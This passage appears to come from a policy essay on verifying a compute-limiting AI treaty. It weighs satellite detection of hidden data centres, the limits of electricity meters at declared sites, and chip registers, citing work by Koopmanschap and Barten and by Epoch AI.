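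Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can still reliably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling for a site with 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. At the example facility's rate per chip, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, and one with 100 would take about nine and a half months.

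The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open study whose classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also caution against concentrating research on detection alone, because progress on the other two tasks may be easier.

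They seem too optimistic about how well meters would work at monitored facilities. They argue that a falling threshold does not by itself weaken control of these sites, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. But the uncertainty in an energy account is proportional to the facility's capacity, so it does not shrink with the threshold. If the treaty lowered its limit from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, the same amount of unexplained energy would be enough for ten times as many violations. A shutdown would still work, but the verifier would have less evidence for deciding when to order one.

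Meters at declared sites can help a little with the search for hidden sites. If a substation delivers 40 MW and the declared facility accounts for 26.4 MW, investigators need to explain only the other 13.6 MW. This could narrow the search for a large site, but a 100 kW site would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Meters could also reveal chips leaving a declared facility. Moving 1,000 accelerators to a secret building would reduce the facility's load by about 1.25 MW. The operator could install electric heaters to replace that load, so inspectors would still have to check the chips' serial numbers. Network records might expose a secret site that trained a model jointly with a declared one, but not a site that worked alone.

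The chip register would probably contribute more than the meters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They think many of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Each verified count at a declared facility would make that number more certain. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers.
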